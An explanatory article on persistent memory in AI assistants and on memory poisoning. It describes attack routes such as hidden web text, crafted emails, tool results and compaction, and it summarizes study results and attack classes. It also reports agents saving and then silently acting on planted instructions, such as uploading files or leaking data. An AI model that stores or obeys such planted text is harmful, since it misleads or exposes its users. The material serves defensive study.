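# Persistent memory in AI assistants: planted falsehoods, user control and portability

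## What an AI assistant remembers

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini combines a large language model, which produces text in response to text, with the software around it. On its own, the model retains nothing from one conversation to the next. An assistant with persistent memory keeps some information after a conversation ends and uses it in later ones. For example, a user who mentions a new job in March does not need to explain it again in June.

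An AI assistant's persistent memory is kept outside the model in a memory store, which may be a list of saved facts, a searchable database or a folder of files. Saving something there does not alter the model. In a later conversation, software selects some of the entries and adds them to the model's input along with the user's question. The model uses these entries as it would any other text in its input, and it usually has no independent way to check where they came from.

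### What the products keep

The simplest kind of memory is a list of facts that the user can open and read. ChatGPT's list dates from April 2024, according to OpenAI's June 2026 announcement *Dreaming*. ChatGPT added to it only during a conversation, and usually needed a strong cue, such as a request to remember a July trip to Singapore. Gemini has a similar list. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives as examples a standing request for vegetarian recipes and a note that the user owns no car.

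A list covers only what somebody thought to put on it, so the companies also let their assistants draw on old conversations. According to OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, a dietary preference that the user asks ChatGPT to remember goes on the list, while a passing remark about liking Thai food stays in the chat history and may come up when the user asks what to have for lunch. Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* gives the example of a user who once discussed comic-book characters and later gets a birthday party theme based on a favourite one. In Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, the user asks what they discussed about a topic and Claude searches the earlier chats, with the search shown as a step in the conversation.

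With automatic summaries, software writes the user's profile. In OpenAI's method, called "dreaming", a background process reviews many conversations and writes a current picture of the user. It revises this picture over time, so that "going to Singapore in July" becomes "went to Singapore in July 2026". The user can read and correct a summary page, but OpenAI's help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, warns that this high-level view may omit details. That makes it harder to audit than a plain list that shows every stored entry.

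Agents, meaning assistants that can take actions with tools, often keep their memory in files, and OpenClaw, an autonomous assistant, is a well-known example. In an example from Anthropic's developer documentation for a file-based memory tool, a user asks for help with a customer service ticket, Claude checks a memory directory for earlier context, and the developer's own application carries out each read or write that Claude requests. The contents of these files can affect what an agent does. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on assistant memory, gives the example of a stored note that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain outside address. An agent with that note and an upload tool can send files there.

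Most products mix these kinds. At the end of 2026 the position was as follows.

| Assistant | What it keeps | Default setting |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Saved memories, past chats and an automatic summary; on some plans also files and connected apps | OpenAI states none for personal accounts; the newer "improved memory" is off in healthcare and regulated workspaces |
| Claude | Short topic files; search of past chats on paid plans | Memory is on for Free, Pro and Max plans and off for Team and Enterprise, according to Anthropic |
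| Gemini | Saved info and past chats; connected Google apps and a memory summary for some users | Past chats are on, according to Google; apps need an opt-in |
| Copilot, personal account | Key details from conversations | On wherever Microsoft offers it |
| Copilot, Microsoft 365 account | Saved memories and, since autumn 2026, chat history | Saving is on, according to Microsoft |

Google groups Gemini's personalisation features under the name Personal Intelligence and asks users to opt in before Gemini draws on Gmail, Photos or their search history. Past chats have a separate switch. Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence* points out that this switch stays on even for people who tap "Not now" when Gemini offers them Personal Intelligence. The past-chats feature reached free users outside Europe in February (9to5Google, 2026). *Google rolls out Gemini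 Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) describes the summary page's release in November, officially for adults in the US on a paid plan, though the page also worked on a free account abroad.

Copilot's memory defaults depend on the account. On personal accounts, memory is unavailable in Brazil, mainland China, Israel, Nigeria, South Korea and Vietnam. On work accounts, an administrator's setting takes precedence over the user's and is also on by default. Copilot on a Microsoft 365 account is also meant to ask before it saves something that looks important. In most countries, people who use Claude, Gemini or Copilot on a personal account and never open the settings will end up with a memory store.

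### Two ways of writing an entry

Something has to decide what goes into the store. Pulipaka and colleagues distinguish two designs by which part of the system does this.

In the tool-based design, the model that talks to the user also saves information, by calling a tool that writes an entry to memory. In the external-manager design, the model only answers the user, and a separate program reads the exchange and selects what to keep. The usual example is Mem0, a memory system that developers can attach to an assistant.

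This matters for security because when the model saves its own entries, any caution it shows towards a suspicious passage applies to what it saves. An external manager may save the passage even if the assistant ignores it. Mem0 also works asynchronously, and Pulipaka and colleagues point out that by the time it runs, the hostile text is already in the system and it is too late for a defence that acts during the conversation.

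They put ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in the tool-based group. That fit ChatGPT's saved memories, but dreaming runs in the background over the chat history, which is much closer to what a manager does, even if OpenAI runs both parts. Anthropic moved Claude in the opposite direction, from a summary that software refreshed every 24 hours to saving topics during the chat. Anthropic's reason is speed. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the next conversation already has the new date. OpenAI's reason is coverage, because a system that waits for someone to say "remember this" misses most of what people reveal in passing. Neither approach is obviously wrong, and a product can use both.

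### From writing to answering

Pulipaka and colleagues put the whole process into two short formulas. M is the memory store before a conversation. U is what the user brings to the conversation, and it has two parts: q, the question, and d, any document, web page or email that comes with it. W is the memory writer, R is retrieval (choosing entries and placing them before the model) and G is the model generating a reply. After the conversation, the store becomes

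M' = M ∪ W(U, M)

which is everything in the old store plus whatever the writer produced. In a later conversation the user brings a new input, U', and the reply y is

y = G(U', R(U', M'))

Retrieval uses the new question to select some entries from the enlarged store. The model then answers using both the question and those entries.

For example, in March a user asks for a week of packed lunch ideas and mentions being allergic to peanuts. The user attaches nothing, so d is empty. W returns one entry, "User is allergic to peanuts", and M' now contains it. The user gets the lunch ideas and closes the window.

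In June the same user opens a new chat and asks for a Thai dinner menu for six, without mentioning peanuts. Retrieval has to find the allergy among perhaps hundreds of entries. Many systems search by similarity of meaning. Software turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that can be treated as a direction in space, with related texts pointing in similar directions. It then measures the angle between the request and each entry, usually by its cosine, and returns the closest entries. The allergy is closer to a dinner menu than a preference for bullet points is, so G receives the allergy along with the request and leaves out the satay sauce.

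Each step can fail separately. The writer may save nothing, sometimes by design. Claude does not store health topics unless the user turns on a setting for sensitive subjects, and Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* illustrates the setting with a gluten allergy. Microsoft designed the consumer version of Copilot never to personalise on health information, whatever the user chooses. Retrieval may miss the entry if the June question is about what to bring to a school fair. Or the model may receive the entry and suggest peanuts anyway. The user sees a menu with peanuts in it in every case, so Pulipaka and colleagues measure writing, retrieval and use separately.

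The first formula simplifies by using a union of sets, which can only grow, while real products also merge, rewrite and drop entries. Microsoft says Copilot combines related memories and updates outdated ones, and dreaming does the same on a larger scale.

### When an outsider does the writing

Prompt injection is text from an outsider that a model wrongly follows as an instruction. It is possible because the user's request and an attached document both reach the model as text, and models do not reliably distinguish the user's instructions from material they are only meant to read.

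Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to summarize a recipe page, and the page's owner has hidden text in it telling any AI assistant to praise a certain brand of peanut butter. Without persistent memory, the harm is usually limited to a bad summary in that conversation. Even if the user doesn't notice, the next chat starts without the hidden text.

Memory poisoning means causing an assistant to store a false fact or an unauthorised instruction that affects later conversations. Microsoft's security researchers used nearly the same definition in February 2026, and added that the assistant then treats the planted material as a legitimate user preference. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, has an entry for memory poisoning. Prompt injection is a common way to poison an assistant's memory, but it can also have other results, and an outsider can instead trick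 a user into pasting in the harmful text.

In a second version of the allergy example, the recipe page contains a hidden passage aimed at the memory store. When the user asks for the same summary, the passage leads the memory writer to save a false entry that the user has outgrown the peanut allergy. In the notation, d contains the outsider's text, and W(U, M) returns an entry that the user never supplied. Weeks later, the user asks for a Thai dinner. This new input, U', contains nothing from the recipe page, and the outsider doesn't know about the dinner. Retrieval returns the false entry, as it did the true one, because it is about food and allergies.

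The true entry may well be retrieved too, leaving the model with two entries that contradict each other. The formulas provide no way to choose between them, because M is only a set of entries without provenance (a record of where each entry came from, when the system saved it and on whose authority). Worse, "has outgrown the allergy" reads like an update to an older fact, the kind of revision OpenAI built dreaming to make, so a system designed to stay current could plausibly favor the false entry.

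Persistence also creates what Pulipaka and colleagues describe as a one-to-many effect, in which a single document can influence every later conversation where the entry comes up. The entry stays in the assistant's memory even if the owner of the recipe page deletes the hidden passage the next morning. A user who notices peanuts in the menu has little reason to think of a web page from several weeks ago.

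Many wrong memories arise without an attacker. In OpenAI's example of a stale memory, a user back home in California asks for takeaway and gets a list of places open at five in the morning in Singapore. The user cannot easily tell from the answer whether the memory behind it is stale or planted. In either case, the repair starts with opening the memory store and finding the entry.

### One store, two questions

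Security researchers mostly study who may write to an assistant's memory store, while privacy lawyers mostly study who may read, change or erase its contents or take them elsewhere. Both groups are dealing with the same entries. A peanut allergy, for example, is health information that the user may want to keep from an employer, and it is also a fact that an outsider could falsify. If the user cannot see the entry, it is harder to protect and to correct.

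People other than the user can sometimes see or control what an assistant remembers. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, an organisation's owners cannot open a member's individual memories, but the exports that administrators can run include memory entries. An owner who turns memory off for the organisation deletes every member's memories at once. On ChatGPT, a parent can manage some memory controls on a linked teenager's account.

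Transferring memories between assistants can also transfer false ones. Gemini lets new users paste in a summary that a rival assistant has written about them, and saves the details for later chats. If the old assistant had stored the false entry about the allergy, the user may unknowingly pass it on to Gemini in the summary.

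## How a false memory gets saved

In the recipe example, a passage hidden on a web page led an assistant to record that its user had outgrown a peanut allergy, although the user had never said so. This can happen only if the memory writer treats a stranger's sentence as information about the user worth saving, and most current designs do little to prevent that.

### One stream of text

The model receives the user's words, the web page and the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) as one run of text. Software can label the parts, but nothing forces the model to follow the labels. This makes prompt injection possible. It also means that when several sources appear together, the model cannot reliably tell which of them a claim came from, according to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026).

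Saving then removes most of the remaining clues. A memory writer often condenses what it reads into a short third-person note, such as "User has outgrown peanut allergy", just as it does with the user's own words. The note leaves out the page's address and the fact that the text was invisible on screen. Dash and colleagues found that current systems have no robust way to track where an entry came from, which is why some proposed defences attach a source label. They also found that systems typically save whatever the model has chosen without further checks.

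The source of a planted memory can become even harder to trace over time. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed a single planted instruction through five memory systems and found new copies of it in all five. An agent retrieves the instruction, acts on it, and saves an account of what it did. If the instruction was to forward invoices to a certain address, the store now also holds a true record of the agent forwarding one. Someone checking the store would find the outsider's instruction supported by what looks like established practice.

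### Six ways in

Some links open an assistant with a prompt already filled in. When a user clicks one, perhaps an AI summary button beside an article, the assistant receives text that the website's owner wrote. The owner can use that text to request the summary and also to have the assistant save a lasting note that the website is a reliable source. The system reads all of it as the user's message, so it stores the note as the user's preference. Even a perfect record of where each memory came from would list the user as the author. Microsoft's researchers have caught companies using such links.

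Persuading someone to paste text has the same effect. For example, a user might copy a long prompt from a forum because it promises better answers, paste it without reading to the end, and so tell the assistant in their own message to remember something they never noticed. Users also paste in the summaries that Gemini accepts from rival assistants, though for a legitimate purpose. Dash and colleagues didn't test links or pasted text, because they assumed an attacker who cannot send anything through the user's own messages. This omission matters because these two routes probably need the least technical skill.

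In a hidden-text attack, the user only asks the assistant to read a web page, document or email. It looks normal to a person, but the software extracts all its text, including white text on a white background or type too small to see. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a threat model from the security company Forcepoint in which hidden text on a page becomes a "fact" that an agent trusts weeks later in unrelated tasks. If the assistant reads email so that the user doesn't have to, the text doesn't need to be hidden.

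An agent also fetches material that the user never pointed to. If the user asks it to find a free afternoon, it may call a calendar tool, and everything the tool returns goes into the model's input, including an invitation from a stranger. *Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which one such tool result plants an entry in memory that stays inactive until the user discusses a sensitive subject such as money or health.

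Yang and colleagues measured how often five memory systems saved text planted in a tool result. They gave agents running GPT-5.6 Luna sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, and added the text to one result in the first task. Four of the systems saved it in about 98% or 99% of runs, counting rewritten and partial versions. Mem0, which extracts individual facts, saved it in 61%, or 77% after the researchers refined the text for it. *MemPoison* (2026) also demonstrated successful attacks on three systems that save selectively.

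The agents carried out the planted instruction in that first task in only 21% to 25% of runs, so the four systems with near-perfect storage usually saved the text even when the agent had not acted on it. Their near-perfect rates are less surprising given that the memory systems received a record of the whole session, including tool results. A system that keeps detailed notes on everything will also keep the attack. Pulipaka and colleagues had warned of this weakness in external managers.

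When several people share one memory store, an attacker can plant a false memory without the victim doing anything. A hospital might run a single agent for all its staff and let it learn from everyone's questions, so that a problem solved for one doctor helps the next. An attacker with an ordinary account asks the agent questions, the system saves the exchanges as useful examples, and a colleague's later question retrieves them. The same problem arises when several agents write to a common store, since any of them can bring in outside text that the others will later read.

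The last route is a step that developers call compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long job the agent periodically summarizes the work so far and saves the summary. The system reads the entire session to write it, and may include a claim from a web page alongside the user's own instructions without distinguishing between them. A claim that appears several times is more likely to be kept because it looks important.

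### What triggers a save

After outside text reaches the model, something still has to trigger a save for the attack to work. Dash and colleagues identify four write channels (routes by which content reaches the memory store) and distinguish them by what triggers the save and what determines its wording.

Most directly, the system reads an explicit command to remember something and stores what the command specifies. The system prompt may also contain a standing policy to save anything relevant or insightful, leaving the model to judge what qualifies. Memories can also be saved during compaction, which is triggered by a size limit or the end of a session. Finally, some agents save a reusable procedure, often called a skill, after completing a task. No one tells the agent to do this; it recognises that it has solved a new kind of problem and writes down the steps.

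Behind these channels lie nine structural vulnerabilities. Two belong to the model: the confusion of commands with data and the failure to attribute sources. Two more come from the way developers write prompts. Saving policies are vague, and the prompts used for compaction rarely ask the model to separate trusted from untrusted material. The other five are in the surrounding system:

- Nothing checks an entry between the decision to save it and the save.
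- All sources share one input.
- An outsider can influence when compaction happens, because a long document uses up the available space.
- Nothing inspects a new skill before the agent stores it.
- Agents that refine their own skills treat every step that ran without an error as proven, so later versions build on a planted step and may come to depend on it.

Dash and colleagues derive six classes of attack from this. They tested them on two agents, OpenClaw and Nous Research's self-improving agent Hermes, in a benchmark called MPBench. The percentages are the share of test cases in which the planted instruction, or a paraphrase of it, reached the memory store.

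| Attack class | What the outsider supplies | Write channel | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | An order to remember something | Explicit instruction | 18.3% | 42.7% |
| Conditional command | An order that takes effect when the user gives a common reply, such as "yes" | Explicit instruction | 67.9% | 76.0% |
| Salience-driven compaction | One claim repeated in several forms | Compaction | 45.1% | 85.2% |
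| Policy-conformant fact | A plausible false statement, with no order | System-prompt policy | 8.3% | 64.5% |
| False precedent | An invented record of a past success | System-prompt policy | 31.7% | 73.3% |
| Skill procedure | An extra step in a task that becomes a skill | Experience to procedure | Not applicable | 58.3% |
| Average | | | 34.3% | 66.7% |

MPBench has 3,240 attack cases across seven kinds of work, from email to running scripts. In each case, the agent does a task that involves the outsider's text, and a separate model then looks for the planted instruction in the agent's memory store. Both agents ran on the GPT-OSS-120B model with their default settings.

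A plain order to remember something succeeded least often on Hermes, and on OpenClaw only the plausible false fact did worse. Making the order take effect only after the user says "yes" nearly quadrupled its success rate on OpenClaw, probably because the reply then looks like consent from the user, the only person entitled to give it.

Dash and colleagues conclude from the gap between the two agents that the more freely an agent writes and retrieves memories, the easier it is to exploit. Hermes has a broader policy than OpenClaw on what to save, and it compacts its memory once it reaches 2,200 characters, roughly a page of text. It also loads its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas they describe OpenClaw as searching memory only when the agent calls a search tool. Once stored, a planted entry influenced a later session in 64.7% of cases on Hermes and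 17.4% on OpenClaw.

The mechanism is convincing, and because both agents used the same model, a difference between models can't explain the result. But the two products differ in many other ways, so a stronger test would vary only the saving policy within one agent. The rates may not carry over to other models. In the email, Slack and web cases, the researchers also gave the agent the outside text in a block marked as untrusted instead of letting it fetch the text with a tool. That label could well make the attack harder than it would be in normal use.

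An outsider may not need to supply a falsehood. Suppose an agent sensibly backs up the company accounts before editing them but skips backups for scratch files. If its memory keeps only the scratch-file jobs, it may conclude that backups are unnecessary. *MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested problems of this kind on six models, using 1,016 pairs of clean and manipulated cases. Each manipulation altered one thing: the saved content, the evidence behind it, the situations it seemed to cover, the choice of experiences to keep, or the order in which the agent merged them. Each type of change could lead to bad decisions later. Sometimes reordering was enough, even when every experience was genuine and successful. However, the researchers set the selection and the order themselves, and a real attacker would need some way to influence both.

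### One email

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) reports an attack that requires only the victim's email address. The attacker sends one message and gets no feedback. They don't know which model the agent uses, what is already in its memory or when it will open the message. The agent may read the inbox because the user asks it to, or during a routine background check while the user is away.

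Zhang and colleagues' system, MEMGHOST, uses a small language model to write the emails. They trained the model by letting it practise on an imitation agent. They then put each email among ordinary ones on a working mail server and checked the real agent's memory afterwards. The 56 test cases were new to the model and covered false facts and false preferences that could affect matters ranging from health to money.

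OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 saved the false entry to memory in 96.4% of background checks and in 94.6% of cases where the user had asked about the inbox. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved it less often, in 73.2% and 51.8% of cases respectively. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since.

Zhang and colleagues also tried five well-known hand-written forms of prompt injection, none of which saved anything on either model. A developer who tested with those alone would have concluded that both agents were safe. The trained emails aim to make the agent lose track of where the content came from. According to Zhang and colleagues, they work because their phrasing leads the agent to treat the content as its own reusable knowledge rather than as something a correspondent said.

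A successful attack also had to go unnoticed. In background checks the user often sees no message, and on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 the visible output never revealed the attack. When the user asked about the inbox, one weaker model, MiniMax-M2.5, saved the false entry almost every time, but in most cases it exposed the attack by including its reasoning in the reply. When the user asked OpenClaw to report what it had checked and done, it saved the false entry less often, in 67.9% of cases, and the attack stayed hidden in only 7.1% of cases. Without such a question, the email led to a changed answer in 87.5% of the background cases on OpenClaw.

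Press coverage has cited a different number from the paper, a 49% storage rate on Meta-SecAlign, a model that its developers trained to ignore instructions in outside material. The exact figure, 49.07%, matches 53 of the benchmark's full 108 cases and cannot come from only the 56 that Zhang and colleagues hadn't used to train the attack. Including the other 52 probably made this result somewhat easier to obtain than the others. The model's protective training clearly didn't solve the problem, but it's hard to say how much it helped because the results give no rate for the same model without it.

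The experiment starts with the email already in the inbox, so it leaves out spam filters. Zhang and colleagues reply that email authentication checks whether a sender may use an address, not whether the agent should remember the content, and that attackers can write from hijacked or legitimate accounts. Those points seem right, but a filter that stopped half of the messages would still halve the number of victims. Every run also began from a clean template workspace, while a real user's agent may have months of notes.

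### What earlier attacks took for granted

Researchers had shown well before this that poisoned memory could mislead an agent, but under conditions that favoured the attacker. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) assumed that the attacker could add entries directly to the store and examine the model that turns text into embeddings for retrieval. The later request also had to contain a special trigger phrase. Under these conditions, the store returned malicious entries 82% of the time, although they made up fewer than one in a thousand of its entries. Chen and colleagues had in mind stores run by an outside company, or knowledge bases that draw on pages anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. An outsider has no such access to the list of facts in somebody's ChatGPT account.

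*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that uses only ordinary questions and needs no direct access to the memory store. In the medical version, the attacker's questions lead the agent to reason that one patient's data is now stored under another patient's number. The system saves the question together with that reasoning, so the agent in effect writes the false record itself. When a doctor later asks about the first patient, the system retrieves the record as an example to follow. MINJA got malicious records into the store in 98.2% of attempts on average, but it requires a store that all users share.

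Sunil, Sinha and colleagues argued in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (January 2026) that the MINJA tests were idealised in another way, because the memory store held little besides the planted entries. They repeated the attack on a health-record agent. With GPT-4o-mini and an empty store, it succeeded in 62% of attempts. When the store already held six harmless entries, two of them about the same patient, it succeeded in 6.67%. With a small Llama model, the success rate fell from 53% to zero.

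Those drops are large, but they mostly concern what happens after a record is stored. On the Llama model, the attack still got almost 100% of its records accepted even as its success rate fell to zero. For GPT-4o-mini, the acceptance rate fell to 27%, but Sunil and colleagues' measure depends partly on whether retrieval selects the planted record, so it isn't a pure storage rate. When they let the agent retrieve ten records at a time instead of three, the attack's success rate on GPT-4o-mini rose back to 38%. The study is also small, with one pair of patients and two models that were already old. Its agent matched texts by counting the character changes needed to turn one into the other, a much cruder method than comparing embeddings.

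Yang and colleagues ran a larger version of the same check on newer systems. They put around 50 harmless conversations in each system's memory before the attack. Four of the five systems still saved the planted text more than 95% of the time. The fifth, Mem0, saved it about as often as it had in the same tasks without the extra history. The existing conversations therefore did little to prevent a false entry from being saved, though in all five systems they made it less likely to be retrieved later.

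## From a stored falsehood to a changed answer

Once saved, the false entry about the peanut allergy changes an answer only if the assistant retrieves it when the user later asks about dinner and the model uses it to plan the menu.

### Three gates

The steps work like three gates in a row, so the chance of a changed answer is the product of the chances of getting through each one:

P(changed answer) = P(written) × P(retrieved | written) × P(used | retrieved)

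The vertical bar means "given that". The second term covers only entries the system has stored, and the third covers only stored entries it has retrieved and given to the model.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a thousand people ask their assistants to summarize the recipe page, and the false entry gets into half of their memory stores, or 500. When those 500 people later ask about dinner, the assistant retrieves the entry for 80% of them, or 400. The model relies on it in half of those cases, so 200 people get a menu with peanuts. The end-to-end rate is 20%, although no single stage stopped more than half of the attempts that reached it.

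That is the rate for one question. People ask about food again, and each new question gives the stored entry another chance. The first gate stays shut, though, for the 500 people whose assistants never saved the entry, and they remain safe however often they ask. For the other 500, the chance that any one question goes wrong is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the chance of getting through n questions unharmed is 0.6 multiplied by itself n times. Across all thousand people,

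P(at least one bad menu in n questions) = 0.5 × (1 − 0.6ⁿ)

This comes to 20% after one question, 46% after five and nearly 50% after ten. Treating the original 20% risk as independent for each question would give 67% after five, which is too high because it exceeds the share of people who have the false entry.

Even the corrected sum assumes that the questions are independent, which is probably wrong because the entry, the retrieval system and the model are the same each time. If the entry's wording is a poor match for the way a user talks about food, the system will repeatedly fail to retrieve it. In the extreme case, the result of the first question determines the outcome of all the others, and the rate stays at 20% no matter how many follow. For five questions, the true figure would normally lie between 20% and 46%.

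### Measuring the gates

Pulipaka and colleagues measured all three gates in *Hidden in Memory* (May 2026). They built 700 pairs, each with a document and a false memory for it to plant. The documents came from 15 kinds of source, including news articles, legal filings, code and patents. In 500 pairs, the false memory was about the user's preferences, beliefs or circumstances, which the paper calls behaviour goals. In the other 200, it was about what an agent should do, such as where to send files. They used the same attack text for every pair. A separate model checked whether the stored entry had the meaning the attacker intended, so saving something harmless did not count as a successful attack.

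In the tool-based design, where the assistant saves its own memories, GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in 99.8% of the behaviour cases, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.6 in 95%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 64.2%. In the 200 agent-action cases, Claude's rate fell to 6.5%, or 13 cases. The paper also gives a count of 15, which matches the number of cases where at least one of several versions of the attack worked.

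All six models stored less when an external manager did the saving. GPT-5.5 fell to 75% on the behaviour cases and Claude to 13.6%. Pulipaka and colleagues suggest this is because the assistant first had to repeat the false claim in its reply, and the manager then had to pick it out. Consistent with this, Yang and colleagues found much higher storage rates for most of their memory systems, which received a record of the whole session, including tool results. An external manager therefore seems to give less protection when it receives more of the session.

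The models also responded differently when they saved nothing. Among the agent-action cases where nothing reached the store, Claude openly refused in 61%, often telling the user that the document contained a suspicious instruction. GPT-5.5 openly refused in only 2% and almost always carried on without comment in the rest, which gave the user no reason to distrust the document.

For the second and third gates, the researchers used 400 of the false memories, half of them behaviour goals and half agent actions. They started a new conversation for each, without the document but with the false memory already stored, so that a model that rarely saved anything was still tested on the full set. The behaviour tests were chats of three to six turns, and the agent tests ran in a simulated OpenClaw environment. Half of the later requests were close to the subject of the false memory ("goal-adjacent"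 in the paper), and half were unrelated to it.

The false memory was much more likely to be retrieved, and to influence the chat, when the chat was related to it. When a separate model chose which memories to retrieve, it picked the false one for 90% to 95% of related chats and 3% to 8% of unrelated ones. Once the assistant was given the false memory, it influenced between 42% and 85% of related chats, depending on the model, and at most 6% of unrelated ones.

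The paper's abstract and introduction define its headline figure for agents, 60–89%, differently. The abstract defines it as the share of retrieved memories that led an agent to do what the attacker wanted, while the introduction defines it as the rate at which agents retrieved the memories at all. The results tables match the abstract's definition. Retrieval on related agent tasks was 94% to 98%, and the rate of use after retrieval ranged from 60% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 89% (Gemini 3.1 Pro). The abstract omits that this range applies only to related tasks. On unrelated tasks the rate was 6% to 17%.

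Pulipaka and colleagues then multiplied the rates at the three gates to get end-to-end rates for five of the six models, leaving out DeepSeek V4-Pro. Each row below covers 100 related requests.

| Model and type of request | Written | Retrieved, if written | Used, if retrieved | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, chat | 94.0% | 95.7% | 45.6% | 41.0% |
| GPT-5.5, chat | 100.0% | 95.0% | 61.1% | 58.0% |
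| Claude Sonnet 4.6, chat | 72.0% | 87.5% | 82.5% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, chat | 92.0% | 96.7% | 83.1% | 73.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6, chat | 99.0% | 94.9% | 73.4% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.4, agent task | 81.0% | 90.1% | 86.3% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.5, agent task | 79.0% | 98.7% | 83.3% | 65.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, agent task | 3.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, agent task | 65.0% | 96.9% | 95.2% | 60.0% |
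| Kimi-K2.6, agent task | 83.0% | 97.6% | 81.5% | 66.0% |

For unrelated requests, the end-to-end rate never rose above 1% in chats or 5% in agent tasks.

Ranking these models only by how often they save false memories would be misleading. In chats, GPT-5.4 saved more false memories than Claude but gave fewer changed answers, because it more often disregarded what it had saved. On agent tasks, Claude avoided harm almost entirely by not saving falsehoods in the first place. It saved only three false entries, and it retrieved and acted on all three. Three cases are too few to conclude much, but the 60% rate of use in the larger test suggests the same pattern.

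Pulipaka and colleagues call the mechanism contextual assimilation, meaning that the model treats the false memory as useful background. The memory doesn't conflict with the user's request, so the model can use it and still answer the request. For example, a menu with satay is a good answer to a request for a Thai dinner, and a made-up liking for some brand fits easily into shopping advice.

The hardest memories to plant were often the most effective afterwards. Instructions to leak private data were among those that models saved least readily, but once one was in memory, every model acted on it more often than on any other kind of agent instruction, at rates from 44% for Claude to 67% for Gemini, counting related and unrelated tasks together. In the tool-based design, invented personal facts were the hardest behaviour goal to plant on every model, yet they influenced 40% of later chats on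 average, nearly as many as invented brand preferences did. A plausible explanation is that models are less likely to accept a claim in a document than the same claim in memory, where it looks like something the user once told them.

A similarity search that always returns a fixed number of entries will return some even when none is relevant. Pulipaka and colleagues tested this on stores of 40 to 60 memories. The false memory came up in 34% to 44% of unrelated chats when the search returned 15 entries, and in 3% to 6% when it returned five. For agents, returning fewer entries didn't help. The false instruction was among the top five for at least 98% of unrelated tasks, because instructions about handling files or messages are so similar to one another.

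### When the gates interfere with each other

In September, Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the same attack under harder conditions in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*. They ran GPT-5.4 in 12 combinations of agent software and memory system. Each memory store held 1,000 harmless entries, some containing the correct answers to the later questions. The false claim entered memory in 40.6% of cases and changed the outcome in 35.7%. Without any planted text, the agents did what the attacker wanted in only 0.35% of cases.

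Pulipaka and colleagues' own writing rates for GPT-5.4 with an external manager were 80.4% on behaviour goals and 61.5% on agent actions. Some of the gap probably comes from the set-up, since the hostile text arrived as one of three search results instead of in a document the user had supplied. But Zang and colleagues had also adapted the older attack for comparison with a new one of their own, so they had no particular reason to make it work as well as possible.

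The 80.5% retrieval rate reported for the May attack can't go straight into the three-gate formula because it counts any memory that came from the hostile text, even if the false claim had dropped out. Multiplying it by the 40.6% writing rate gives 32.7%, already less than the attack's 35.7% success rate. Dividing 35.7 by 40.6 gives a better idea of the last two gates combined, about 88%, so nearly all of the attacker's difficulty in this test was in getting the claim stored.

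Zang and colleagues also found that the gates affect each other. Attackers can make a false memory easier to retrieve by wording it like the questions they expect later, but across four attacks and four memory systems, this rewording cut the average writing rate from 59.4% to 47.3%. The memory writer then undid part of the retrieval benefit by condensing the text. Retrieval was 93.1% when the text went into the store unchanged and 77.9% after the writer had processed it. Multiplying the best writing rate from one experiment by the best retrieval rate from another would therefore be a mistake.

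With their own attack, which worked in 73.4% of cases on average, they varied the conditions one at a time:

- When the agent retrieved a single memory per question, the attack worked in 34% to 39% of cases. With five memories it worked in 67% to 73%, and retrieving more added little.
- Filling the store with 3,000 harmless memories still left a success rate of 59% to 69%.
- When the hostile text was one of ten tool results instead of the only one, the rate fell from between 71% and 76% to between 47% and 52%.

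A large memory store therefore gives a user only modest protection. An agent that reads a planted page along with nine others on the subject is somewhat safer than one that reads only the planted page, because the other nine leave less room in its notes for the falsehood.

### A series of sessions

These tests mostly cover one later request, but people use an assistant for months. *MemoryDojo*, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, follows a single planted instruction through 155 sequences of 3 to 60 tasks. In 93 of them, every task comes from the same area, such as banking. Another 31 mix four areas, and the last 31 repeat those mixed sequences, each starting with about 48 earlier conversations in memory.

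The benchmark measures an attack's success by the share of later tasks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, and by the share of whole runs in which this happens at least once. The table gives both figures, in that order, for agents running GPT-5.6 Luna. The first column gives results for attack text that the researchers had refined for each memory system.

| Memory system | One area | Mixed areas | Mixed areas, after earlier conversations |
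|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 44.0% / 71.0% | 8.2% / 46.8% | 4.7% / 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 9.3% / 30.1% | 2.7% / 25.0% | 1.5% / 12.9% |
| Letta | 46.3% / 50.5% | 14.3% / 37.9% | 0% / 0% |
| Mem0 | 21.0% / 39.8% | 6.4% / 32.3% | 2.6% / 21.8% |
| Memora | 29.8% / 66.7% | 8.4% / 60.5% | 5.3% / 45.2% |

A small risk per task can add up to a large risk over a run. After the earlier conversations, agents using Memora obeyed the planted instruction in about 5% of tasks, but at least once in 45% of runs.

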